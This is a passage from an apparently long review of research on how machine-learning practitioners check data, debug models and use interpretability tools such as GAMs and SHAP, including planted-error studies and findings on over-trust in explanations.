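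Even some of those five could be due to chance. The ranking has at least 21 categories of difficulty, so testing each one against five factors would mean more than 100 tests, and about five of those would fall below *p* = .05 even if no factor were related to any difficulty. Amershi and colleagues don't say how many tests they ran. The result for tools is hard to explain by chance, and the result for education is at least consistent with a steep fall in the table.

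### Rating a team's maturity

Years of experience are a crude measure of how well a team works, so Amershi and colleagues also made an "activity maturity index". For each of the two workflow stages on which they spent the most time, respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with six statements about their team. The statements were that the team had goals for the work, did it consistently, had largely documented its practices, had mostly automated them, measured how effective they were and kept improving them. The index is the average of the six ratings.

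Respondents also rated the effectiveness of their team's practices at that stage from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the two ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two measures put people in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.76 across stages, and the researchers concluded that the index was valid.

This is weak support because each person supplied both ratings in the same questionnaire. People who are proud of their team tend to rate it highly on everything, which produces a correlation even if the team's models are poor. Patel's students had all overrated their own models. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that they had "no objective baseline". They could have looked for one in records of how often a team's models failed after deployment, or how long repairs took.

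The statement about documentation is the most relevant to unwritten judgment because it directly concerns whether a team has written down how it works. The paper doesn't report the answers separately, so readers can't compare, for example, how well teams had documented labelling and evaluation.

### Four sentences on debugging

The paper's four-sentence subsection on debugging explains that engineers have to deal with a model's errors and uncertainty as well as programming bugs. Several respondents suggested using models that are easier to interpret, or visualising how less interpretable models behave. Microsoft Research tested interpretability tools the following year. Respondents also divided systems with several models into separate layers to make errors easier to trace. Judging by the captioning system, this helps less when the models are entangled.

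The most specific remark about finding a fault is in the subsection on evaluation. One respondent wrote that somebody on the team looks at the errors in a category where the model does badly, and that they "then hypothesize to figure out problem source." It isn't clear how many errors the team looked at, why one explanation seemed more likely than another, or how anyone tested that explanation.

### How data scientists checked their own results

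Earlier research at Microsoft covered checking in more detail. In the summer of 2014, Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 data scientists from eight parts of the company for an hour each. The data scientists mostly analysed how software behaved and how customers used it, and some built predictive models. The researchers identified five working styles, from advising managers to building systems that collect data. They chose not to count how often each theme came up.

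Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues followed up with a quantitative survey, published in 2018 as *Data Scientists in Software Teams*. Of the 2,397 employees they invited, 793 (33%) responded. From 532 answers about how people spent their time, they identified nine groups, the largest of which did a little of everything. Only 38% of respondents officially belonged to the data science profession, and about half built predictive models. Zimmermann, DeLine and Begel worked on all three of these studies, and some people may have answered both surveys because both went to internal mailing lists. Agreement between the surveys is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between surveys at two different companies would be.

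Some interviewees described in detail how they checked data. One, who judged whether a software update was ready, wouldn't accept crash data from engineers without asking why they had measured it that way and taken that many samples. Another didn't trust automatic usage records alone. Their team surveyed about 10% of users, compared the answers with those users' records, and used the comparison to interpret the records of the other 90%.

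In a third case, a machine-learning specialist was building a model to detect unusual server behaviour, but nobody had a list of which past events counted as unusual. The specialist and a program manager went through the data together and repeatedly revised their decisions about which events should have triggered an alert. Any accuracy score for the model therefore depends on their judgment in labelling the events.

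In the survey, Kim and colleagues asked how respondents made sure their data and results were correct. Respondents compared results with independent sources or past figures, plotted the data, looked at individual records, and asked colleagues to review their reasoning. Some used the product themselves and checked whether the system had recorded what they did. Others repeated the analysis, which can reveal unstable results but not a wrong assumption that every run shares.

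One respondent described checking whether two figures made sense together. If 20% of customers download a program from one source, but that source accounts for 80% of the activated licence keys, its customers are activating 16 times as many keys per person as everyone else. Either the data are wrong or customers are doing something nobody has understood. A computer can easily make this comparison, but someone who knows how downloads and licence keys are related has to think of it first.

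Many respondents weren't satisfied with their methods. Kim (2020), in *SE4DA*, a later article about both studies, quotes one as saying, "Honestly, we don't have a good method for this." Kim explains that data scientists often write a program using a small sample and then run it on far more data, spread across many machines. Hours later it may crash or give a suspicious result. Data scientists can't easily write a test beforehand, because they haven't seen all the data and don't know what the right answer should be.

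It can also be unclear whether to fix the code or the data. In one bug report that Kim cites, a program split text in the wrong places because its author had specified the separator incorrectly. One person might call this a coding error and another a data problem, and either changing the code or cleaning the data could fix it. Kim argues that debugging tools should therefore deal with code and data together.

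Language models have made it even harder to agree on what counts as a failure. Nahar and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and surveyed others, of whom 182 answered questions about language-model features. One interviewee said the hardest question was "What is a bug?" and that it had caused many arguments. About 77% of survey respondents reported problems with laborious manual testing. Another interviewee said the team couldn't fully automate the work because "it requires us to keep our brain on." The researchers emailed 12,878 people and fewer than 3% replied, so these figures may not be typical even of Microsoft.

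### What people knew about their datasets

Data scientists in the 2018 survey complained that documentation was scarce and usually out of date. They had to ask the people who had collected a dataset what it meant. They worried that newcomers would assume the software that collected the data worked correctly, and one advised, "When it comes to data, trust nothing."

Amershi and colleagues describe a similar problem: a dataset may combine records from periods when its structure was different. A single engineer can remember these "unwritten details", but keeping up this "tribal knowledge" becomes a burden on a larger project. Suppose a software update changed the unit of a waiting-time column from seconds to milliseconds. An engineer who remembers the update will know why the numbers became a thousand times larger, but a newcomer might spend days looking for a fault in the model.

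In Collins's terms this is relational knowledge, since the engineer could explain it in a sentence. Amershi and colleagues mention other researchers' proposal to give every dataset a datasheet describing its characteristics, like those that come with electronic components. A datasheet would help with the change of units if the engineer realised the change was worth recording.

AI systems that write code have since given people another reason to write such knowledge down. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft developers in August 2026 what AI allowed them to do that they couldn't do before. Of the 331 whose answers they analysed, 12.4% described new kinds of work, such as directing AI agents and setting standards for them. Developers reported writing down what they had previously kept in their heads so that the agents could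 use it. The survey covered software developers in general, and fewer than one in ten of those invited replied. The researchers didn't examine what the developers had written for the agents.

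## Data scientists look for planted errors with interpretability tools (2020)

Some of the Microsoft engineers in Amershi and colleagues' 2019 survey thought interpretable models would be easier to debug. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested two interpretability tools, programs that show which inputs or internal parts of a model drive its outputs. The researchers put known errors into a dataset, trained models on it, and watched whether data scientists using one of the tools noticed the errors.

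Researchers who plant an error know it is there, so unlike interviewers they can also count the people who missed it. But they decide what counts as an error, and participants have about an hour with data they have never used before.

### Six problems from six interviews

To choose realistic errors to plant, Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company for about 40 minutes each. They used thematic analysis to identify six common problems. Five concerned data: missing values, changes over time, duplicate categories, redundant inputs and arbitrary categories. The sixth was that it is hard to improve a model by looking at only a few of its mistakes.

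They built all six into a task based on the Adult Income dataset, a public extract from the 1994 US census. Each record gives one person's age, education, occupation and so on. The model predicts whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

### What the two tools display

A generalized additive model (GAM) has a separate function for each input and adds up the results:

score = base + *f*(age) + *g*(education) + *h*(hours worked)

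Each function can have any shape, and the tool can draw it as a graph because it depends on only one input. The score is in log-odds, which convert to a probability. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of a high income, and higher scores mean a higher chance.

Suppose the base is −1.0 and a 37-year-old gets +0.2 for age, +0.6 for a degree and +0.2 for working 45 hours a week. The total is 0, so the model gives this person a 50% chance. If the graph for age jumps to +0.9 at 38, the same person scores 0.7 a year later and has a 67% chance.

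SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) explains a model after it has been trained. It uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. The players are the model's inputs, and the payout is the difference between a given prediction and the model's average prediction.

Suppose a model gives people a 24% chance of a high income on average. For one person, knowing only their age raises the estimate to 34%, knowing only their education raises it to 44%, and knowing both raises it to 70%.

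| Order | Age adds | Education adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 10 points | 36 points |
| Education first | 26 points | 20 points |
| Average (SHAP value) | 18 points | 28 points |

The two SHAP values add up to 46 points, the difference between 24% and 70%. (Kaur and colleagues' plots used log-odds here too.) With 14 inputs, there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations of known and unknown inputs, so SHAP software relies on shortcuts. Researchers also have to decide what "not knowing" an input means. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compare eight versions of SHAP that use different definitions.

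Both tools draw three kinds of plot: a bar chart that ranks inputs by the average size of their contributions, a graph of one input's contribution at each of its values, and a breakdown of a single prediction.

A GAM's plots show exactly how the model works. SHAP explains a separate model, in this case one made of many decision trees, and its explanations can mislead. Misleading explanations probably weren't the main difficulty in this study, though. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that people can generally trust SHAP on a dataset where a GAM is as accurate as the model SHAP is explaining, and the two models in Kaur and colleagues' study performed almost equally well, scoring 0.907 and 0.904 on held-out data.

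### What 11 people noticed

The 11 participants worked at a large technology company, in roles ranging from intern to machine-learning researcher. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated their familiarity with the tools at 4 and with the dataset at 2. Each received a short printed tutorial and a notebook (an interactive document for running code) with the data, a trained model and one randomly chosen tool. Six used the GAM and five used SHAP.

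After exploring on their own, the data scientists answered ten questions, six of them about the problems from the interviews. The researchers marked generously, counting any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing as noticing a problem.

| Problem | In the task | Question | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | How does age relate to income? | 4 of 11 |
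| Changes over time | All records date from 1994 | Would the model work on current data, after adjusting for inflation? | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" listed separately | How does type of employer relate to income? | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education included twice, as a name and as a number | How does each relate to income? | 3 of 11 |
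| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | How do hours relate to income? | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples | 20 people the model had misclassified | How could you improve accuracy using these? | 8 of 11 |

The researchers asked almost directly about the two problems that participants noticed most often. Asking whether a model from 1994 would work today suggests most of the answer, and people who have to improve a model using 20 examples will probably realise that 20 aren't enough. The other four questions contained no such hint. The 11 participants noticed those four problems in 11 of 44 possible cases, or 25%.

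Some of the four problems were also less serious than others. Recording education twice splits its importance between two bars, so an input with an importance of 0.8 may appear as two inputs with 0.4 each and rank below age at 0.6. That could mislead someone about which inputs matter, but it doesn't necessarily make the predictions worse. Someone might also see the bands for weekly hours as a design choice and not mention them.

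On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. These ratings are high for people who had missed three quarters of the less obvious problems, but they don't prove overconfidence, because the researchers asked about the plots and not the data. Someone could read the graph for age correctly without realising that some of the ages were false.

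### The spike at age 38

An example with invented numbers shows how the false ages affected the model. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 high earners, and each age around 38 has 100 people, 30 of them high earners. The researchers choose 100 high earners at random and change their age to 38. If three of them were already 38, that age gains 97 high earners and now has 127 among 197 people, or 64%. Each neighbouring age loses three high earners, which leaves 27 among 97 people, or 28%.

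A model trained on these records learns that people aged 38 are more than twice as likely to have a high income as people aged 37, which is true only in this dataset. The held-out records presumably contained the same false ages, so testing wouldn't have revealed the mistake, just as it hadn't revealed the forum spam described in Patel's interviews.

Both tools showed a clear spike at 38, but only four of the 11 participants got credit for questioning it. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test on the ages and found that it agreed with SHAP. This participant concluded "All's good!" and gave the maximum confidence rating of 7. But the test used the same false ages, so it was bound to agree. Counting the people at each age would have been more useful, because it would have shown far too many at 38.

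The tools described the models correctly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that data scientists may want to know whether something went wrong when an input was processed. A SHAP value doesn't show this, since it only measures how much the input changed the prediction. To find the error, a data scientist has to notice the spike and question whether people's incomes really jump at age 38 and fall again at 39.

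Several participants trusted the tools for reasons unrelated to the plots. One didn't fully understand SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool must show them for a reason. But two others largely gave up on the tools, including one who couldn't work out how SHAP calculated its values and wanted to go back and check every answer.

### Rearranged explanations

Kaur and colleagues then ran a survey to see how common these reactions were. They recruited people online and through internal mailing lists, and kept 197 of the 253 responses after removing gibberish and copied text. Respondents saw the same data, models and tools, but only as images and prepared results, so they couldn't run their own code to investigate a strange plot.

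The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Two groups saw the normal plots, either from the GAM (49 people) or from SHAP (51). For the other two groups (51 and 46 people), the researchers rearranged the input names in the bar chart and in the breakdowns of single predictions, so that the inputs that mattered least appeared to matter most.

They preregistered the comparisons, meaning that they committed to them in writing before analysing the data.

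| Measure | GAM compared with SHAP | Rearranged compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at reading the plots | GAM higher | No difference found |
| Confidence in understanding the plots | GAM higher | No difference found |
| Mental effort | GAM lower | No difference found |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No difference found | No difference found |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | GAM lower, but only with rearranged names | Lower |
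| Readiness to deploy the model | No difference found | No difference found |
| Suspicions about the data or model | No difference found | No difference found |
| Suspicions about the tool | No difference found | No difference found |

People had less confidence in the model when they saw nonsensical explanations, so they didn't accept every chart without question. The difference is too large to put down to chance (*F*(1, 101) = 25.05, *p* < .001), although the reported 101 degrees of freedom should be about 193 with 197 respondents. But they were no less willing to deploy the model, and no more likely to say that something seemed wrong. Rearranging the names had no measurable effect on how accurately people read the plots, presumably because the questions were about what the plots displayed, such as which input ranked third.

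With about 50 people per group, the survey could easily have missed modest differences. The researchers also made 40 comparisons without adjusting for the number of tests, so they could expect about two significant results by chance. The GAM's advantage over SHAP was consistent across three measures, but three of the researchers had introduced the GAM software in a paper the year before, so an independent comparison would be useful.

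About two thirds of respondents (67.5%) rated the model ready to deploy, while 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% gave it a low rating. Kaur and colleagues see this as a sign that people over-trust the tools. The comments partly support this. One respondent said the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they were more likely to inherit assets. But most of those who favoured deployment relied on intuition from earlier projects, and one cited good performance figures. These people may have paid little attention to the explanations, which would also be why rearranging the explanations made no difference.

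Only 5.6% of respondents accurately explained the score axis on the plot that breaks down a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so for each of the other two plots. Around half didn't understand the axis at all, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions. Someone making that mistake might read a score of +0.9 for age as a 90% chance of a high income.

### Experience helped a little

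People with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately. They were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable, and less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues call the correlations between experience and these two confidence ratings strong, but at −0.17 and −0.27 they are weak, with experience accounting for about 3% and 7% of the variation in the ratings. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses.

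The individual comments don't follow a simple pattern either. A respondent with two months' experience worried that the people in the spike would soon be older and that the model didn't account for this. Another, with four years' experience, saw no "red flags" even though the names in the plots had been scrambled.

People who felt they understood the plots tended to read them more accurately (*r* = 0.49), and those who read them more accurately were less willing to deploy the model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) similarly reports that the better people understood visual explanations of biased models, the less they trusted the models.

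### Unfamiliar data, low stakes and a short tutorial

Data scientists normally have longer than an hour to get to know their data, and they can ask the people who collected it. Baghele (2021), in *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, repeated much of the study with ten data scientists at ING Bank, using data about credit, which is more familiar to people who work at a bank. Baghele again replaced some values with the average, this time for the age of a person's credit accounts. Nine of the ten noticed the resulting spike, compared with four of the 11 in Kaur and colleagues' study.

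They did no better on the less visible errors. One person noticed the duplicate categories, two noticed the redundant inputs and one noticed the arbitrary bands. On average, they rated their willingness to deploy the model at only 2.85 out of 7. Some thought its accuracy was too low, and others wanted to know how the inputs were correlated or didn't fully understand the explanations. None said they trusted a tool because it was popular.

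The better result for the spike may be due to the subject matter, the participants or the procedure. Baghele's participants spoke their answers, so they may have mentioned doubts that they wouldn't have bothered to type. One participant who wondered aloud why the spike was there still gave the maximum rating for both understanding the explanation and finding it reasonable. Another proposed removing the affected records and retraining the model, which would have tested whether those records were causing the spike.

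The stakes were low in both studies. Kaur and colleagues paid their participants about $20 regardless of how well they did, and nobody would face consequences from a bad model. People might check more carefully if a mistake could cost their employer money, but they might check less carefully under a deadline, so it isn't obvious which way the low stakes affected the results.

A stronger objection is that the tutorial may have taught too little. Kaur and colleagues based it on the tools' own documentation, and few respondents could explain an axis afterwards. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) cites their study as a reason to provide better tutorials, and begins its test of another tool with one. All ten practitioners in that test received the tutorial, so the test can't measure the tutorial's effect.

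People may also do better when they know what kind of error to look for. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) asked online workers whether a model's training data contained the missing-value error. Those who saw GAM or SHAP plots did better than those who saw only predictions or who saw plots from another tool, LIME. So people who were asked about the error could see evidence of it in the GAM and SHAP plots. Kaur and colleagues' participants had to suspect a problem without being asked, as practitioners do when a bug raises no error message.

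Some practitioners interviewed for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) said the explanations from these tools didn't always make sense, and they avoided the tools when the stakes were high. Besides debugging, companies use the tools to persuade colleagues and customers.

### The same task without a tool

The 2020 study had no group working without an interpretability tool, so it couldn't show whether the tools helped or did harm. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added such a group. They randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five groups and gave them the income data with two of the earlier errors, the false ages and the duplicate education column. One group had only ordinary programming tools. Two groups saw plots from the GAM or SHAP, and two used interactive programs from Microsoft and Google with many more options.

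| | Ordinary tools | GAM plots | SHAP plots | Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | Google's What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 24 | 25 | 22 | 23 |
| Average time (minutes) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used (out of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Correct answers | 59.2% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 41.7% |

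The groups with interpretability tools were much faster but got fewer questions right. The researchers accepted two of the five options for each question as correct, so random guessing would score 40%, which makes these groups' scores even worse than they look. Guessing is an imperfect comparison because the wrong options were designed to be tempting, but these groups still gained little from the plots.

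The group with ordinary tools had some access to explanations. The researchers gave them code for ranking the inputs and a link to software for explaining single predictions, and one hint contained a plot that the other groups saw automatically. Hints alone probably don't explain this group's higher score, because people using the interactive programs took just as many hints and did no better than those with simple plots. The main difference may be that the group with ordinary tools had to read documentation and write code to get an explanation, so they spent longer thinking about the data.

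Kaur and colleagues describe what the other groups did as satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an answer that seems good enough. Experience didn't prevent it, though people who had spent more hours with such tools were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that looked most obvious in the plot. Accuracy was negatively correlated with confidence (*r* = −0.25), whereas the correlation in the 2020 survey was positive. The earlier questions mostly tested whether people could read a value from a plot, while the new ones asked them to draw conclusions from it, and feeling sure of the plot may be less helpful for that.

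The researchers paid everyone the same $25 and acknowledge that rewards for good answers might have changed the result. They cite a maze-puzzle experiment in which people relied less on incorrect AI advice under different payments and levels of difficulty. Their own experiment shows that ready-made plots can lead people to stop too early on a short, artificial task, but not that a team with weeks to work on a model would do better without them.

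### Later tests, including real fraud cases

The test closest to real work is the 2026 study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several of whom worked for Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. Their 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about cases after being shown a model's score. Some of the cases were real financial transactions. Sometimes participants also saw a SHAP-style explanation, in one of eight versions.

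None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. Three of them increased people's confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.5 to 1.6. Accuracy depended far more on whether the model's score was right. These results support the concern about over-trust, and they come from better-qualified participants and more realistic material. But the participants were judging individual cases, not looking for faults in the model or its data. The researchers also tested only data in tables, and explanations for images may work differently.

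People can benefit from explanations when they have a way to check them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify charts of changing values. Highlighting marked the part of each chart that the AI had supposedly used, and was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Participants first practised on 20 charts, learning the AI's real answer after each one. Their later predictions were less accurate with the 70% and 55% correct highlighting than with the fully correct highlighting, and the result for 85% was inconclusive.

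Even among participants shown fully correct highlighting, only some did well. This was the only group whose ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy. Practitioners usually can't tell how correct an explanation is, so they don't know when to trust their sense of having understood it.

The way an explanation is presented can also affect trust in a model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which 83 online participants saw a biased model explained with different amounts of superfluous material. The extra material led to unjustified support for the model. The participants were members of the public, but some of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study had also cited the mere presence of charts as a reason to trust a model.

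Practitioners can now ask a language model to interpret a SHAP plot for them, but this may not solve the problem. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested this with a model that predicts consumption. The researchers corrupted the model's inputs by making past values too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. They then asked judges, apparently also language models, whether each prediction was reliable. The judges caught 30% of the corrupted cases without a written explanation, but only 15% when they also had one written by a language model. The explanations described the SHAP values faithfully, but the SHAP values came from false inputs, as they had for the people aged 38.

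## What companies use interpretability for

Kaur and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools help people notice errors. Companies also use these tools for other purposes, such as persuading an auditor that a model is legal or telling a bank's sales staff why the bank turned down a loan. Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people at 20 companies about this work for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020). The semi-structured interviews averaged 52 minutes.

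The interviewees worked in banking, healthcare, social media, transport and other fields, and 17 described themselves as data scientists or machine-learning engineers. Hong and colleagues chose interviews over observation to cover many industries. They first recruited people they knew, then asked those people to suggest others.

### Who needs explanations, and when

Hong and colleagues describe three roles, although one person can have more than one of them:

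- Builders design, train and test a model, and connect it to the company's other systems.
- Breakers look for problems with the model, often without being experts in machine learning. They include doctors and other specialists in the subject, product managers, and auditors who check that the model is legal.
- Consumers use the model's output to make decisions. They often work for the same company, for example as loan staff at a bank.

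Interpretability work starts before a model is built. One data scientist in finance went through lists of possible inputs with business staff and asked which they expected to matter. In heavily regulated industries, some model builders and auditors together write a "model white paper" that explains what each input means and why using it is legal.

During development and testing, builders made up test cases with the specialists, investigated surprising predictions and ranked the inputs by importance. The head of a consultancy found the top-ranked inputs rather banal and learned more from the fifth or sixth. Builders also compared each model with earlier versions, but had no established method for this. Many had tried SHAP or LIME, but they were often uneasy about both. LIME explains a prediction by making small changes to the input and seeing how the output changes, and one builder said that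 it gave very different results depending on the random seed.

Once a model is in use, it can be hard to tell whether a fault comes from the model. One interviewee asked a data scientist to check a model's parameters before installing it, and the data scientist said to reuse the ones from last time. The interviewee said the "grueling part" was working out which side had the problem and then finding the right people to fix it.

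People who work with a model's predictions want reasons they can use. Bank representatives have to tell customers why the bank refused a loan, and they also want to know what would get it approved. An engineer who stops an oil pump because a model detected a fault has to justify the cost to a manager.

Builders also use explanations to win their colleagues' trust. The data scientist in finance gave auditors and compliance staff plots that they could show to their own superiors. As they came to trust his work, his team gained more freedom over which models it used and how closely it had to monitor them. An explanation that is convincing but wrong could therefore lead a team to monitor a model less than it should.

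### Negotiating over a model

Hong and colleagues argue that interpretability in companies is a continuing negotiation, in which people with different knowledge compare what they expect a model to do and agree on what it should show them. Researchers often treat interpretability instead as a property of the model, or as a match between the model and one person's understanding of it.

A senior data scientist at a healthcare company said that it took several discussions to choose information that doctors found relevant and could act on. The team could have shown doctors the ten highest-ranked of the model's perhaps 200 inputs, but doctors can't act on every input that predicts well, such as a patient's age, and one doctor told the team that doctors always looked at five things. The data scientist said that talking to people in other roles also revealed inputs that the team had coded incorrectly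 and others that were badly biasing the model.

So the discussions helped with debugging as well as with designing the display. They also carried a risk, because doctors who see only the five things they already check may not learn that a prediction depended mainly on something else. The consultant had found the less obvious inputs the most informative.

Builders can test some disagreements by experiment. The head of machine learning at an internet company used shape constraints, which limit how an input can affect the output. Her example was a promise to users that a higher grade average or score on the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, would never count against an applicant.

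Suppose that 60 of 100 past students with a grade average of 3.7 did well at law school, but only 22 of 40 with an average of 3.8 did. A model that follows the data closely will predict 60% for the first group and 55% for the second. With the constraint, its prediction can't fall as grades rise, so its best fit is about 59% for both groups, because 82 of the 140 students did well. If the dip was due to chance, the constraint will barely reduce accuracy on held-out data, if at all, and users get a rule they can understand.

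If accuracy falls sharply, either the users' expectation is wrong or the data is odd in some way. For example, many of the students with a 3.8 may have come from a college that marks generously. The head of machine learning said she lacked good tools for finding out which. The consultant called clients' firm but mistaken beliefs about their own business "superstition".

Hong and colleagues' account of negotiation is persuasive, but it probably makes communication look more central than it is, because they invited people who had dealt with interpretability problems or needed to explain their models to others. Most of them built models, so the account of a doctor asking for five things, for example, comes from a data scientist's memory. The doctor might have described a different disagreement.

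### Six kinds of question about a model

In *Gamut*, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) watched data scientists use a tool built for exploring models. They first interviewed four senior machine-learning researchers and five practitioners about what people should be able to ask of a model. From these interviews and earlier research, they identified six kinds of question, which they illustrated with examples about a model that predicts house prices.

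| What someone wants to know | Example |
|---|---|
| Why the model made a prediction | What contributed to this house's predicted price of $250,000? |
| How several predictions compare | What distinguishes five houses in the same neighbourhood? |
| What would happen if an input changed | How would an extra bedroom affect the price? |
| Which cases are similar | Which other houses have similar features or prices? |
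| Where the model is unreliable | Is $400,000 believable for a new house if most of the training data were older houses costing up to $300,000? |
| Which inputs matter most | Does it make sense that floor area, year built and location come top? |

Gamut displays a GAM, a model that adds up a separate function for each input. It shows a graph for each input, a breakdown of individual predictions and a table of the data, all linked.

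In one example, the model predicts almost the same price for two houses, $190,606 and $188,620. The first house has a quality rating of 8, which adds $22,295, while the second has a rating of 6, which subtracts $14,340. Quality alone would put the first price $36,635 above the second, but the predictions differ by only $1,986, so the other inputs must offset $34,649 of that gap. Someone who saw only the two prices might assume the houses were much alike.

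Twelve data scientists at Microsoft, half of whom had only a year's experience with machine learning, each used Gamut for an hour and a half. After a tutorial, each chose two models on subjects such as house prices or heart disease, wrote down guesses about how the models worked, and explored them while thinking aloud. They also answered about ten prepared questions on each model.

All 12 participants answered the questions and said they would like to use Gamut on their own data. Hohman and colleagues hadn't planted any errors, so the study shows that people could find information in the plots, but not that they would notice a faulty model. The researchers did see participants eagerly interpret explanations without first asking whether the explanations were correct, as some of Kaur and colleagues' participants later did with the false ages.

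### Simple explanations and complete ones

Hohman and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which summarise a whole model, from local ones, which describe a single prediction. A global explanation is simpler but leaves things out. A local explanation can account for every dollar of one house's predicted price, but it may not apply to the house next door. Beginners in the study tended to prefer local explanations, while more experienced people used global ones more often and the most experienced moved easily between the two.

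One participant noticed that the common habit of looking only at the most important inputs can miss a substantial part of a single prediction, because many small contributions sometimes add up. For example, if a model predicts a price from 36 inputs and the 30 least important each add $1,000, a summary of the top six leaves out $30,000.

Participants also adjusted explanations to their audience. One who often reported to decision-makers chose what to emphasise and what to play down, but insisted that "you have to always lay out everything." The healthcare team in Hong and colleagues' study simplified its explanations more, because doctors had no use for a long list.

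### Engineers receive most of the explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, spoke to about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation tools. Most of them struggled to work out why a model performed badly, and some hoped explanations would help. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells explanation tools, interviewed this group.

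The other 30 or so described how their organisations had used explanations. About half of these organisations were businesses, and the rest were universities and non-profits. The explanations mostly went to engineers checking a model before release. Bhatt and colleagues list eight selected uses, five for engineers and three for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. Loan applicants themselves rarely see an explanation. Hong and colleagues similarly observed that a model's consumers are often the company's own staff.

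One company built models to recognise drivers' facial expressions on video. Its engineers used heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that appear to influence a prediction. A model trained to detect raised cheeks turned out to focus on the mouth, presumably because people raise their cheeks when they smile. It could therefore fail when a driver raised their cheeks without smiling. Bhatt and colleagues don't mention a follow-up test, such as covering the mouth to see whether the prediction changed.

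The engineers found heatmaps helpful for a single video but couldn't combine them across 100 million frames. The mouth's position changes between frames, so averaging the heatmaps would reveal very little. They considered grouping similar heatmaps automatically, but someone would still have had to inspect and label each group.

An insurance company wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, expecting these to be drivers similar to the customer. The calculation was slow, and it often picked out highly unusual drivers who influenced everybody's premiums. The company had wanted to find similar drivers, who aren't necessarily the ones with the most influence on the model.

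### Explaining language models

These studies were mostly about models that predict a number or a category. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked on explaining models that process text, between December 2023 and September 2024. Their table lists ten from industry and five from universities, though elsewhere they give the split as nine and six.

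Eleven of the 15 interviewees said the methods they used weren't sufficient for their goals. SHAP and LIME were the most popular, and most people used them for classification tasks such as detecting hate speech. Both methods run a model repeatedly with parts of the text changed, which the interviewees considered infeasible for large language models.

Other tools show what happens inside a language model, which processes text in a series of layers and normally produces a prediction only after the last one. A method called the logit lens translates the state of each earlier layer into the words it comes closest to. In *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 13 philosophy graduate students tried this method on a small Llama model.

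Nine of the ten students who finished found something potentially interesting. One student looking for gender stereotypes wrote a prompt that listed pairs such as "actor: actress" and ended with "pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several middle layers before the model output "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student wasn't sure how to draw a general conclusion. Doing so would have required testing many other occupations and differently worded prompts, and the students struggled to design such experiments.

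Lincroft and colleagues then built PatchLens, a browser tool that also lets people copy a layer's state from one prompt into another and see whether the answer changes. They compared it with an existing teaching tool in a study of 61 non-experts. The study was inconclusive about whether people learned more with one tool than the other, but 21 of the 32 who used PatchLens wrote their own prompts, compared with one of the 29 who used the existing tool. The study doesn't show how a company's engineers would use such a tool. Lincroft and colleagues note that almost all the evidence on how people read explanations comes from studies of other methods, including those that rank inputs.

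### How far to believe people who say explanations help

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty-six said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. But 15 of the 34 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, so at least seven of those 15 were among the people who had found the methods helpful. Sixteen had chosen a method partly for its popularity, and only ten because rigorous research supported it.

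Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer. They also acknowledge that Kaur and colleagues had seen enthusiastic users misread explanations. Most of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed were dissatisfied, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because a method can help someone and still fall short of what they need.

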